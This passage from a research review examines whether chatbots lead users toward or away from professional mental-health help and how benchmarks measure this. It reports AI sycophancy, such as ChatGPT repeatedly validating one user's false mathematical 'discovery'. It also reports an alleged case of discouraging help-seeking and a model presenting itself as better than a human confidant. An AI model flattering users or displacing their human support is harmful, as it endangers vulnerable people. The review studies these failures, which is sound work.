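Some conversations have instead led users to outside support. In 2023, the news site TODAY reported on a boy whose mother had taken him to 17 doctors over three years for chronic pain. She typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a spinal cord disorder. She then joined a Facebook group for families of children with the syndrome and made an appointment with a new neurosurgeon, who confirmed the diagnosis.

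According to The New York Times, Allan Brooks, one of the seven people in the November 2025 suits, spent three weeks in conversations with ChatGPT that convinced him he had made a major mathematical discovery. He asked it more than 50 times for a reality check, and it kept reassuring him. He then described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him that the chance of its being real was close to zero. Gemini had the advantage of starting a new conversation, without three weeks of earlier agreement. Its answer helped Brooks break out of the delusion, and he later joined a support group for people with similar experiences.

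These success stories have much the same limits as evidence as the lawsuits do. Newspapers report them because they are striking, and the boy's mother might have found the right surgeon another way. In the survey by Maples and colleagues, 30 of about 1,000 students who used Replika credited it with stopping them from attempting suicide. They may be right, but a chatbot can help someone through a suicidal crisis without anyone else learning that they were in danger.

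In a New York Times essay in August 2025, the journalist Laura Reiley wrote that her daughter Sophie, who was 29, had confided for months in a ChatGPT persona called Harry before she died by suicide. Harry urged Sophie to reach out to someone and to seek professional support. She was already seeing a therapist but hid her suicidal thoughts from the therapist. She told Harry that she did not plan to tell anyone, although she did tell her parents roughly two months before her death. Reiley argues that Harry gave Sophie a place to talk about the danger she was in while hiding it from people who might have stepped in, but she does not accuse it of turning her daughter against people.

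## Whether chatbots lead people towards or away from professional help

Laura Reiley's daughter was seeing a therapist, but getting an appointment is only one part of getting help. A chatbot can affect some parts without affecting others.

Suppose a woman has slept badly and cried most days for two months. To get care, she has to notice something is wrong, decide she needs help, choose whom to ask, make contact, and stay in treatment. A chatbot could make each of these steps more or less likely.

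| Step | How a chatbot could help | How it could hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | It suggests that her symptoms may be depression | It puts them down to stress at work |
| Deciding it merits help | It explains that two months is long enough to see a doctor | It comforts her enough each night that she lets things go on |
| Choosing whom to ask | It lists free services near her | It becomes the source she chooses |
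| Making contact | It helps her fill in the form or rehearse the call | It leaves her feeling that she has already talked enough |
| Staying in treatment | It helps with exercises between sessions | It becomes the only place where she mentions the worst of it |

The trial of sycophantic models found some evidence that talking to a chatbot can leave people feeling they have talked enough. Beyond that, researchers know most about whether people contact professional services, because health services record referrals and appointments.

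### A chatbot that fills in the referral

In England, NHS Talking Therapies offers free treatment for anxiety and depression, and people can refer themselves through a local service's website. Some of these websites have a chatbot called Limbic Access, which asks for contact details, gives people standard questionnaires about depression and anxiety, and attaches the answers to the referral. If someone reports suicidal intent, the chatbot directs them to emergency services and sends a crisis alert to the local service, according to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*.

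Habicht and colleagues tested the chatbot's effect on referrals in a 2024 study of 129,400 patients. They compared 14 services that had adopted it with 14 similar services that used an ordinary online form. *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, a review on the mental health research blog The Mental Elf, reports that referrals rose by 15% in the chatbot services between the three months before launch and the three months after, compared with 6% in the other services. The chatbot may therefore have added about 9 referrals for every 100 the services had received before.

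The increase was larger among groups that often have trouble getting care. Referrals rose by 39% among Asian patients and 40% among Black patients, compared with 8% and 4% in the other services. Among non-binary patients, referrals rose by 179%, compared with a 5% fall in the other services, but these percentages are probably based on small numbers of patients.

The researchers matched the services but did not randomly assign the chatbot, so services that bought it may also have been trying harder to attract patients in other ways. There was also a commercial interest. Habicht's co-author Rollwage had worked on an earlier study of Limbic Access, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, which states that some of its authors developed and sold the product.

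Patients' comments offer some clues about why referrals rose. Many found the chatbot convenient, and some liked not having to deal with a person. But Sin (2024), in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals*, points out that the ordinary form didn't involve a person either, and suggests that the chatbot's encouraging prompts kept people from abandoning a long list of questions. Asian and Black patients were more likely than white patients to write that they had realised they needed treatment, so the chatbot may also have helped some people decide that their problem merited help. The comments averaged only 51 characters, though, and came only from people who reached the end of the referral.

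Sin also asked what happened to the extra patients after they were referred. According to The Mental Elf, waiting times did not grow relative to the comparison services, and the number of clinical assessments did not fall. But *Preparing for cognitive behavioural therapy* reports that of the roughly 1.7 million people referred to Talking Therapies each year, more than 1 million drop out before finishing treatment. If the extra patients finish at the same rate, 9 more referrals would lead to fewer than 4 completed courses.

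*A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* reports that Rollwage and colleagues found that patients who used Limbic Access waited less time for assessment and treatment, dropped out less and were more likely to recover. In *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement*, a different AI tool, for patients already in group therapy, was associated with a dropout rate 23 percentage points lower. Both studies were observational, and patients who take to a new tool may be more motivated than others and so more likely to stay in treatment anyway.

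We can also infer little about ChatGPT from these results. People who use Limbic Access are already on a mental health service's website, so they have probably noticed a problem and chosen where to seek help. Limbic Access's only purpose is to refer them to a person, whereas ChatGPT can continue the conversation itself. Many people also open ChatGPT before they have decided whether they need help.

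### Naming a problem in private

General-purpose assistants seem to play a part in decisions about whether to seek professional help. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 16% had asked AI about their mental health. Seven per cent of all adults, or over two fifths of those who had asked, had used it to help decide whether to seek professional mental health care. Eleven per cent had looked up symptoms or general information about a condition, and 10% had compared treatments. The poll doesn't show whether the answers made people more or less inclined to seek care.

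Embarrassment is one reason to start with a chatbot. *Developing, Implementing, and Evaluating an Artificial Intelligence–Guided Mental Health Resource Navigation Chatbot* cites research from before ChatGPT suggesting that patients are more comfortable disclosing sensitive health information to a computer than to a person. In the KFF poll, 36% of people who had asked AI about physical or mental health said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately.

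*Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot* reports a US survey that measured how much people wanted to avoid being labelled mentally ill. Among distressed respondents, this desire was the only significant positive predictor of using a chatbot. People who fear the label also tend to stay away from clinics, so chatbots may reach some people who would otherwise get no help. However, the effects were small, and chatbots can also make it easier for these people to keep avoiding professional services.

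Some people avoid confiding in others because they don't want to burden them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support, and recommends that chatbots address the downsides people expect from confiding in someone. People with and without suicidal thoughts in the past year reported broadly similar benefits, but those with suicidal thoughts reported relying more on the chatbot and receiving more replies that could have made harm easier.

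*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) studied people who had used AI in a mental health crisis. It argues that turning to a chatbot is a form of help-seeking and that chatbots could help people reach human support. If help-seeking means turning to another person, though, talking to a chatbot counts only if the user then contacts someone. Someone who types "I think I'm depressed" for the first time has probably made progress, but whether she goes on to ask a person for help depends partly on the chatbot's reply.

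### How many users also see a professional

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for their mental health vary widely. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.7% of secondary school pupils in England had done so in the past year. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had ever done so. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026) found that 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 in a commercial online panel did so in a typical week.

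Much of the difference comes from what the surveys asked. The English survey listed AI among sources of mental health support, alongside specialist services, while McBain and colleagues asked about advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A pupil who complains to ChatGPT about an exam might count that as advice when stressed but not as mental health support. Use is also growing. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, 2025), an earlier survey by the same US team, found a figure of 13.1% in early 2025, about nine months before the survey that found 19.2%, though its wording was slightly different.

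The surveys agree better on whether users also have contact with professionals. Many do.

| Survey | Who answered | Contact with professionals among AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | 24,132 pupils in England, early 2025 | 46% had used formal services in the past year |
| McBain and colleagues | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | 29% had talked to a clinician about their mental health in the past six months |
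| Ueda and colleagues | 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49, October 2025 | 80% had seen a mental health professional at some time |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, early 2026 | 42% saw a mental health professional after asking AI |

The 29% and 80% are calculated from the papers' unweighted counts. Among young people who had not asked a chatbot about their mental health, only 21% had talked to a clinician. In England, 92% of the 662 pupils who used AI had also had some other kind of support. Okechukwu and colleagues conclude that AI supplements other support rather than replacing it.

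The data don't establish that conclusion, because distressed people use more of every kind of help. Suppose 100 distressed teenagers use a chatbot and 40 of them see a clinician, when 50 would have done so without it. Of 100 happier teenagers who don't use a chatbot, 20 see a clinician. A survey would find that chatbot users were twice as likely to see a clinician, even though the chatbot had cut their contact by a fifth. The English survey also didn't record whether the other support came before or after the AI.

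Among the English pupils who used AI, 63% said they would have liked more support than they got, although 56% of those who rated the AI's support found it helpful. This result counts against the idea that chatbots satisfy people so well that they stop looking for help.

### Telling nobody, and going less often

McBain and colleagues report that 63% of young people who asked a chatbot for mental health advice told nobody they had done so, though some may have told someone about their distress without mentioning the chatbot. Only 16% had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor, about the chatbot, so most of the adults who could have corrected bad advice wouldn't have known about it. Users who had talked to a clinician were no more likely than other users to have told anyone about the chatbot, although the survey had too few users to rule out a sizeable difference.

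In the KFF poll, 58% of people who asked AI about their mental health did not follow up with a professional, with a margin of error of 8 points. Some of them will have had a bad week that needed no treatment and others couldn't have paid for it, so the figure doesn't measure how many people AI put off. A comparison with people who had looked up the same problems with a search engine would be more useful. The poll also doesn't suggest that young people who ask AI are particularly likely not to follow up. Of adults under 30, 28% had asked AI about their mental health and 16% had asked without following up, which is 57% of those who asked. Asking without following up is more common among young adults mainly because more of them ask AI in the first place.

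Ueda and colleagues came closest to asking directly whether people use AI in place of professional help. They surveyed 511 people who used AI for their mental health and had ever seen a professional. Of these, 28% said they saw professionals less often since they began using AI, 57% said they went as often as before, and 14% said they went more often. Among the 83 heaviest users, 51% said they went less often.

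Twice as many people reported fewer visits to professionals since they started using AI as reported more, but they weren't asked whether AI was the reason, so this may not mean that AI displaced professional help. Of the 145 people who went less often, 118 were no longer in treatment, and some of them had presumably recovered, moved away or lost their insurance. Among people currently in treatment, 26% went more often and 16% went less often, but some of those who went more often may simply have started therapy after they started using AI.

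The result for heavy users has the same weakness, since someone who loses their therapist may then spend hours with a chatbot. But it is more worrying because people who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users, after adjusting for other characteristics including depression and anxiety. Heavy users also rated help from AI about as highly as help from a professional, while the sample as a whole rated professional help much higher.

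### Studies that recorded contact with services

Few studies have checked whether people who talk to a chatbot go on to get professional help. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* reports a randomised trial that did, though only as an exploratory question. The trial assigned 60 people waiting for eating disorder treatment to either a single chatbot session or a control group. A month later, 15 of the 30 people in the chatbot group had started treatment, compared with 14 of the 30 in the control group.

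With so few participants, the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 22 percentage points to a rise of about 29. All of them had already asked for treatment, and when they started probably depended mostly on when a place became available. The chatbot also followed fixed rules, so it couldn't hold open-ended conversations like those people have with ChatGPT.

Other experiments stop short of measuring whether people contact a professional. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* used imagined situations to study students' intentions to seek professional help.

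### What happens after a chatbot gives a crisis number

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If even a small share of them rang a crisis line as a result, chatbots would be an important route to help. But *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources.

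Evidence on how many people act on a referral is much scarcer than evidence on how often chatbots give one. OpenAI, for instance, has said that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, but that figure doesn't show whether he called anyone. A company can record that a phone number appeared on the screen, and perhaps that the user tapped it, but it can't detect a call from another phone. The crisis line may not learn what prompted the call.

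The chatbot that refers people most often may not be the one that gets the most people to help. As an invented example, suppose one chatbot gives a helpline number to 900 of every 1,000 people in crisis, always in the same stock paragraph, and 5% of them ring, making 45 calls. Another gives the number to only 600 but first asks what would make ringing difficult, and 20% of them ring, making 120 calls. A test that counted referrals would rank the first chatbot higher.

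Some systems involve another person when a user is in crisis. Limbic Access directs at-risk patients to emergency help and alerts staff at the service. In May 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, an optional ChatGPT feature meant to connect people at risk of suicide with someone they trust. NPR reports that setting it up may be hard for someone already in crisis. The feature can help only people who find it and have someone they are willing to name, and people who fear being a burden may be unwilling to name anyone.

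### When the alternative is no care

A common objection to worries that chatbots replace professional care is that many users have no affordable care to give up. Care is indeed in short supply. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a World Health Organization survey in which between 35.5% and 50.3% of people with serious mental illness in high-income countries had received no treatment in the previous year. In the KFF poll, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* found that 32% of people who had used AI in a crisis had no professional or peer available at the time.

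Some of the people surveyed turned to AI because they could not easily get professional care, but most did not. In the KFF poll, 19% of people who asked AI about physical or mental health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason (29% of adults under 30), and 18% gave having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment (38% of adults under 30). The most common major reason, given by 65%, was wanting a quick answer. Four fifths of the AI users in Ueda and colleagues' survey had seen a mental health professional at some time, so they had once had access to care, though they may no longer have been able to afford it.

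Even without a therapist, the woman who can't sleep may have a sister, a family doctor or a free helpline to turn to, and a chatbot could displace any of these. If nightly conversations with the chatbot make the problem bearable, she also may not look for a therapist again when she gets a job with insurance.

Trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list test only part of the objection. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, for example, used this design to measure self-care and symptoms. A good result would show that a chatbot is better than nothing, but not whether its users would have turned down better help.

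To test both, researchers could recruit people with untreated depression who already use chatbots but can't afford therapy. They would offer free therapy to a random half. Within each half, they would pay a random subset to stop discussing their mental health with AI, as Zhao and colleagues paid people to give up AI assistants. Everyone would keep access to a crisis line. The researchers would measure therapy attendance from clinic records rather than participants' memories.

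Among people who haven't been offered therapy, the comparison would show whether a chatbot is better than nothing. Among those who have, it would show whether a chatbot keeps them from attending. If 60 of every 100 people offered therapy attended without a chatbot, but only 45 of every 100 did with one, the chatbot would be keeping 15 in every 100 from treatment. About 170 people with a chatbot and 170 without would be enough to reliably detect a difference that large, but detecting a difference of 5 in every 100 would take about 1,500 in each group.

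A chatbot might ease depression in people who have no other care but keep some people who are offered therapy from going. A survey that combined the two groups could miss both effects.

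## How to measure a model's effect on relationships and referrals

Researchers can measure a chatbot's effect on relationships and help-seeking by looking at what the model writes, what the user does next, and how the user's relationships are months later. Most testing covers only the model's replies, because a company can run thousands of simulated conversations without recruiting participants.

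A good result at one level doesn't guarantee a good result at the next. Suppose ChatGPT suggests that the man with the rent arrears ring his brother. He may be too ashamed to ring, or he may ring and his brother, who has lent him money twice before, may lose his temper and stop speaking to him. A chatbot that never mentions another person may still improve his relationships by helping him agree a repayment plan, after which he feels able to face his friends again.

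### Tests that score the model's replies

The simplest tests send a model a fixed message and grade its one reply. For *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) used 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional bonds with chatbots to draw up a list of behaviours, such as naming the chatbot, preferring it to people, or grieving. Three language models then wrote 368 test messages covering 31 of these behaviours. Another model, Qwen-3, rated each reply as low, medium or high on eight traits. Four traits encourage companionship: excessive agreement, human-like claims, efforts to keep the user talking, and presenting the AI as better than people. The other four maintain a boundary, for instance by suggesting human contact or admitting that the model can't replace a professional.

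Kaffee and colleagues tested four models in 2025, and all of them encouraged companionship more than they kept boundaries. The models seldom presented themselves as better than people. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to point users towards other people when they wrote about love or friendship, but when users disclosed loneliness or distress, it and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries. Some of the grading is debatable because it treats follow-up questions as a way of retaining the user if they go beyond what the user needs to know. For example, if a user writes that she has had a terrible week, asking "What happened?" might count against the model, though a friend or a nurse would ask the same.

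Kirk and colleagues used a similar method to look for a trend over time. They sent 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 rate each reply from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The analysis gave every model equal weight regardless of how many people used it, so it tracks the models developers released and doesn't measure what the average user experienced.

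The same team's steering experiments help show how much that rise might matter. In a separate test with a different grader, each unit of the steering dose raised the score by 2.39 points. The warm and cold halves of their four-week trial differed by 1.5 units on average, or about 3.6 points, which is as much as the trend adds in nearly four years. But social health differed between the halves by only 0.04 SD, which could have been chance. A large change in what a model writes may therefore have little effect on people's relationships, at least within a month.

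HumaneBench, by a group called Building Humane Technology, tests how easily instructions change a model's behaviour. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that the group sent 15 models 800 prompts on subjects including unhealthy attachment and relationship stress. According to ForkLog, the group scored replies from −1 to 1 on eight principles, under three conditions: no special instructions, instructions to put the user's well-being first, and instructions to ignore it. Scores improved by an average of 16% with the humane instructions. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) explains that most models behaved well by default, but only four continued to when told to disregard users' well-being. A companion app can run on the same model as a general-purpose assistant with different hidden instructions, so the assistant's score may not apply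 to the app.

### What the companies test

OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance in its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (a system card is a company's report on its tests of a new model). A language model grades the tested model's replies, and the score is the share that comply with OpenAI's policy on unhealthy dependence. OpenAI chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so failures are more common in the test than in ordinary use.

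In later versions, such as the one in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), simulated users respond to what the model writes and try to draw out bad replies. On emotional reliance, 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced, a difference that OpenAI did not count as significant. On a separate test of conversations with teenagers, the figures were 92.1% and 93.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports lower scores for voice models, which were tested on their own set of prompts, with 82% for the new model and 88% for its predecessor.

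A per-reply score can understate how often users encounter failures. If each reply had an independent 96.1% chance of complying, 55% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one failure. At 98.9%, 20% would. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true shares would be lower, but a drop of less than three points in the per-reply score could still matter.

Results with simulated users also may not predict results with real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored significantly lower than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm (90.1% against 96.7%), but OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies when it tested the model with real users. The simulated users may have pressed the model harder than real people do, or the test with real users may have been too small to detect rare failures. OpenAI says it will investigate.

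Anthropic publishes less that directly concerns relationships. Its *Protecting well-being of users* focuses on suicide, self-harm and sycophancy. In its system cards, Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 on user well-being, and Sonnet 5 as similar to earlier models. These comparisons can show that a new model is worse than an earlier one, but not how good the earlier one was.

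### Longer simulated conversations

Outside researchers have compared models from several companies on the same conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses 809 criteria from 26 sources, including HumaneBench. For each criterion, Claude Sonnet 5 played a user in six conversations of up to six turns with each of ten models. Half of these users were teenagers and half were adults. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether the model had shown the behaviour described in the criterion.

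The models were much better at encouraging users to turn to other people than at avoiding a bond with the user. In 93% of conversations, they encouraged users to set protective boundaries and confide in people they trust. But they avoided inviting the user to continue the conversation in only 2%, using pet names in 13%, and encouraging social isolation in 23%. Each percentage is based on about 60 conversations. Across 12 harmful behaviours related to emotional dependence, the models avoided the behaviour 35% of the time on average, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, did so 60% of the time. On criteria from VERA-MH, a test of replies to people at risk of suicide, models showed the desired behaviour in 67% of conversations and avoided the harmful behaviour in 60%.

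These results come from stress tests. In a sample of the conversations, experts judged that 71% of the simulated users put significant or extreme pressure on the model. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* warns that the scores don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use or directly measure effects on users.

A test that scores a single reply can miss how a model responds when the user presses it. In one conversation, a simulated user felt unheard because their sister had responded to complaints about work with unwanted advice. The user asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better than their sister did. It first distinguished its replies from human understanding, and a test that ended there would have recorded a sensible boundary. When the user pressed the point, it offered "100% focus" and called itself "a much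 cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

GPT-5.6 Luna, the automated judge, may be biased because it was also one of the ten models being scored. Luna and the related GPT-5.6 Terra had the two highest overall scores, which may be deserved or may reflect a bias toward replies like Luna's own. The majority verdict of outside experts matched the judge's in 83% of the cases they reviewed. But the experts often disagreed with one another, and a better judge can't fix criteria that experts interpret differently. On four of the HumaneBench criteria, their agreement ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

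Six turns are also few compared with the months of conversation in the lawsuits. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether earlier turns matter by giving models equally personal messages after different histories, such as one in which the simulated user had confided deep fears and one in which the user had kept to everyday facts. The replies differed, especially in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The total amount of intimate disclosure affected the replies more than its order or its most intimate moment. Most of the differences were smaller but still detectable after four turns of lighter conversation. INTIMA's prompts have no conversation history, so they can't show how a model treats someone who has confided in it for weeks.

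### Measuring referrals

Test suites mostly record whether a reply recommends outside help. The benefit of that recommendation depends on further steps, which researchers can measure separately. The table defines five measures and applies them to an invented example of 1,000 conversations, each with a different user who would benefit from outside help.

| Measure | Definition | Invented example |
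|---|---|---|
| Made | Share of the conversations in which the model suggests outside help | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Apt | Share of those suggestions that suit the problem, such as a debt adviser for rent arrears | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| Specific | Share of the apt suggestions that name a person or service and a way to make contact | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Followed | Share of the specific suggestions that the user acts on within a month | 60 of 300 (20%) |
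| Discouraged | Share of all the conversations in which the model argues against outside help | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |

If nobody follows a vague or unsuitable suggestion, the share of users who follow a referral is:

0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.06

That is 60 people, but suppose 25 of them would have sought help anyway. Suppose also that half of the 40 people whom the model discouraged would otherwise have contacted someone, so the model prevented 20 contacts. The model's net effect is then 60 − 25 − 20, or 15 more people getting help. A test that counted only the model's referrals would give a score of 80%.

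Separating the steps also shows which improvement would help most. With these numbers, suggesting help in every conversation would raise the figure from 60 to 75, while making every apt suggestion specific would raise it to 120. For the man with the rent arrears, a specific suggestion would be "You said your brother has been through this, so could you ring him tomorrow?" rather than the vague "consider talking to someone you trust."

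Researchers would also need to count referrals in conversations that don't call for one. If the model suggested a helpline in 900 other conversations about ordinary bad days, it would make more needless referrals than appropriate ones, and users might learn to ignore them. Researchers would need to count separately how often the model discourages users from seeking help, because a model can both refer a user to help and discourage them from seeking it, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Adam Raine.

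### Measuring what users do and how their relationships fare

Researchers can assess the first three referral measures and discouragement from the conversations alone. To find out whether users followed a referral or saw more of their friends, they need data from outside the conversations, and each way of collecting it has its own bias.

Daily surveys spare people from remembering a whole month. But someone who spends the evening with friends may skip that day's survey, so the missing days may be the most sociable ones. Answering the same questions every day can also lead people to think about their social lives and change them. And people may report what they think the researchers want. Some of Zhao and colleagues' participants may have done this when they reported a larger drop in AI use than their account records confirmed.

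Counts of specific events, such as the dinners alone that Fréget and colleagues asked about, leave less room for interpretation, but they depend heavily on living arrangements. A widow who spends dinner on the phone to her sister reports a dinner alone, while a married woman who eats in silence beside her husband does not. Fréget and colleagues planned to adjust for household size and for whether people had a partner, which makes groups more comparable but doesn't account for how good the company was.

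Another option is to test what people will give up time to do. Kirk and colleagues let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, as a sign of attachment to it. Researchers could adapt this by recording whether people choose to finish early or spend five minutes writing to a friend. This would measure an action rather than an opinion, although people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

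Friends and relatives could report how often they had heard from the participant and whether the participant had asked them for help. They don't share the participant's wish to look sociable, but they see only part of the participant's life. If a man rings his brother less because he has joined a choir, the brother may report only the drop in calls. Participants would also tend to choose their closest friends to give these reports, but ties with colleagues and acquaintances may be the most likely to weaken.

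Clinics, helplines and debt advice services can provide records that don't depend on anyone's memory. These leave out help from friends and from services outside the study, and may not show what prompted the contact. Attendance also depends on waiting lists, so a chatbot that leads more people to ask for therapy may seem to have no effect if the clinic has no free appointments.

Some effects on relationships may appear late, so measuring them can take months. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' AI break, the people who had gone without AI for longer felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group, by 0.18 SD on each measure. Neither difference had been significant when the break ended. But only 442 of the 625 participants answered the later survey, and in Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users, only 37% came back after a year. If people whose relationships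 are deteriorating are more likely to drop out, the results will make the whole group seem to be doing better than it is.

### How many people a trial needs

Even with perfect measures, a trial can miss a real effect if it has too few participants. Suppose a trial has two groups of n people, and scores have an SD of 1. The difference between the group averages will vary by chance, with a standard error (its typical chance variation) of √(2/n). Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance in 5% of trials with no true effect. For an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. Calling the true effect d, this means d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), or:

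n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

To detect an effect of 0.1 SD, a trial therefore needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people per group. Detecting an effect half that size takes four times as many people. The table gives the smallest effect each trial could detect with the number of people it had, assuming equal groups where the exact numbers aren't known.

| Trial | People per group | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
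|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano, Replika or word games | 92 | 0.41 SD |
| Fang and colleagues, text or voice | 327 | 0.22 SD |
| Three-week trial of sycophantic advice | 341 | 0.21 SD |
| Kirk and colleagues, warm or cold models | 800 | 0.14 SD |
| Fréget and colleagues, as planned | 4,000 | 0.06 SD |

The Replika row counts all 183 people who started. If Replika made people lonelier by 0.1 SD, a trial of that size would produce a significant result only about one time in ten. The result would therefore usually be "no significant difference" whether or not Replika did this much harm.

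The formula overestimates how many people a trial needs if the trial measures them beforehand and adjusts for their starting scores. If scores before and after have a correlation of r, the trial needs only (1 − r²) times as many people. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36% of the original number. This partly explains why Kirk and colleagues' confidence interval for social health, −0.02 to 0.10 SD, is narrower than expected from their row in the table. Once a trial is over, its confidence interval is a better measure of its precision than the formula.

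A small trial can also overstate an effect when its result is significant. The p-value that Zhao and colleagues report implies a standard error of about 0.045 SD for their main loneliness result. An estimate had to reach about 0.09 SD to be significant, and they found 0.10. If the true effect were 0.05, the trial would usually have found no significant effect, and any significant estimate in the right direction would have overstated it by more than three quarters. Their result is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

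Finding out who benefits or suffers most takes still larger trials. Testing whether a chatbot affects isolated people differently means comparing two effects, each estimated from only part of the sample. If half of the participants are isolated, detecting a gap of 0.1 SD between the two effects takes about 6,270 people per group, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of that size. In the trial of sycophantic advice, effects did not detectably depend on the strength of people's social networks, but by this formula the trial could reliably have detected only a gap of about 0.43 SD or more. It therefore provides little evidence that isolated users respond like everyone else.

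Measuring many outcomes also requires a larger sample, because each outcome adds a chance of a false positive and the significance threshold has to be stricter to compensate. Fréget and colleagues planned for this by grouping their outcomes into three families and adjusting the p-values within each. A study that used a threshold of 1% instead of 5% would need about 2,340 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD.

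### A study that would join the three levels

No study has yet recorded a model's replies to a group of people and then measured the same people's relationships a year later. An AI company would be well placed to run one with independent researchers because it can assign different versions of a model to different users. OpenAI already tests new versions with real users before release.

The researchers would recruit adults who already take personal problems to an assistant. Before assigning groups, they would ask each participant to name three people they were close to, and would invite those people to take part too. One group would keep the current model. Another would get a version trained to make more appropriate and specific referrals. A third would be paid to go without AI assistants for a month and would then return to the current model. The third group is needed because comparing two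 versions can't show whether both reduce the time users spend with other people.

With participants' consent, a classifier would score their conversations on the referral measures, and human experts would check a sample. Participants would complete daily surveys during the first month and again for two weeks after six months. The people each participant had named would not be told which group the participant was in. Every month, they would report how often they had been in touch with the participant and whether the participant had asked for help. Local clinics, helplines and advice services would supply records of contact. Everyone would complete questionnaires on loneliness and social networks at the start, after six months and after a year.

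The study would need about 800 people per group at the end to detect a difference of 0.1 SD in loneliness after a year, assuming final scores correlate at 0.7 with starting scores. If 40% dropped out, it would have to start with about 1,330 per group, or 4,000 in all. That would probably be enough to study referrals as well. If one version's referrals led 6% of users who need help to get it and another's led 12%, detecting the difference would take about 350 such users per group, or just over a quarter of those who start.

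If the new version made better referrals but no more people contacted a service, the researchers could ask users what had stopped them. If more people got help but were just as lonely a year later, the help may have solved their practical problems without changing their relationships. If friends heard more from the group without AI than from either group with it in the first month, better referrals would not have made up for the contact that AI displaced.

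## Design choices that may protect outside relationships

AI companies have changed their chatbots in ways meant to protect users' relationships, but researchers have tested only a few of these changes for effects on users' social lives, such as loneliness or time with others. They have tested some others only for effects on the model's replies. Several common features seem to have had neither kind of test, and the table lists these as untested.

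| Design choice | How it is meant to work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming users less | Friends seem less demanding by comparison | Social lives: slightly higher satisfaction, same time with others |
| Moderating relationship-seeking | Users grow less attached to the chatbot | Social lives: less attachment, no clear change in social health |
| Asking about people in the user's life | The user thinks of them as possible help | Untested |
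| Helping to prepare a real conversation | The conversation happens, and goes better | Untested, though some users credit it |
| Making specific referrals | The user has an easy first step | Replies only, mostly on whether a referral appears |
| Limiting memory | The chatbot seems less like a friend | Social lives: no clear harm or benefit from memory |
| Personality settings | Users can pick a less warm or less agreeable style | Untested as a menu, though trials have compared styles |
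| Break reminders | Long sessions end sooner | Untested |
| Time limits | Users have more time for other people | Untested, though a complete break reduced loneliness |
| Trusted contacts and parental alerts | Someone who can help learns of a crisis | Untested |
| Tools that help people support one another | The user's effort goes into a human relationship | Tested on the messages people write |

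### Affirming less and courting less

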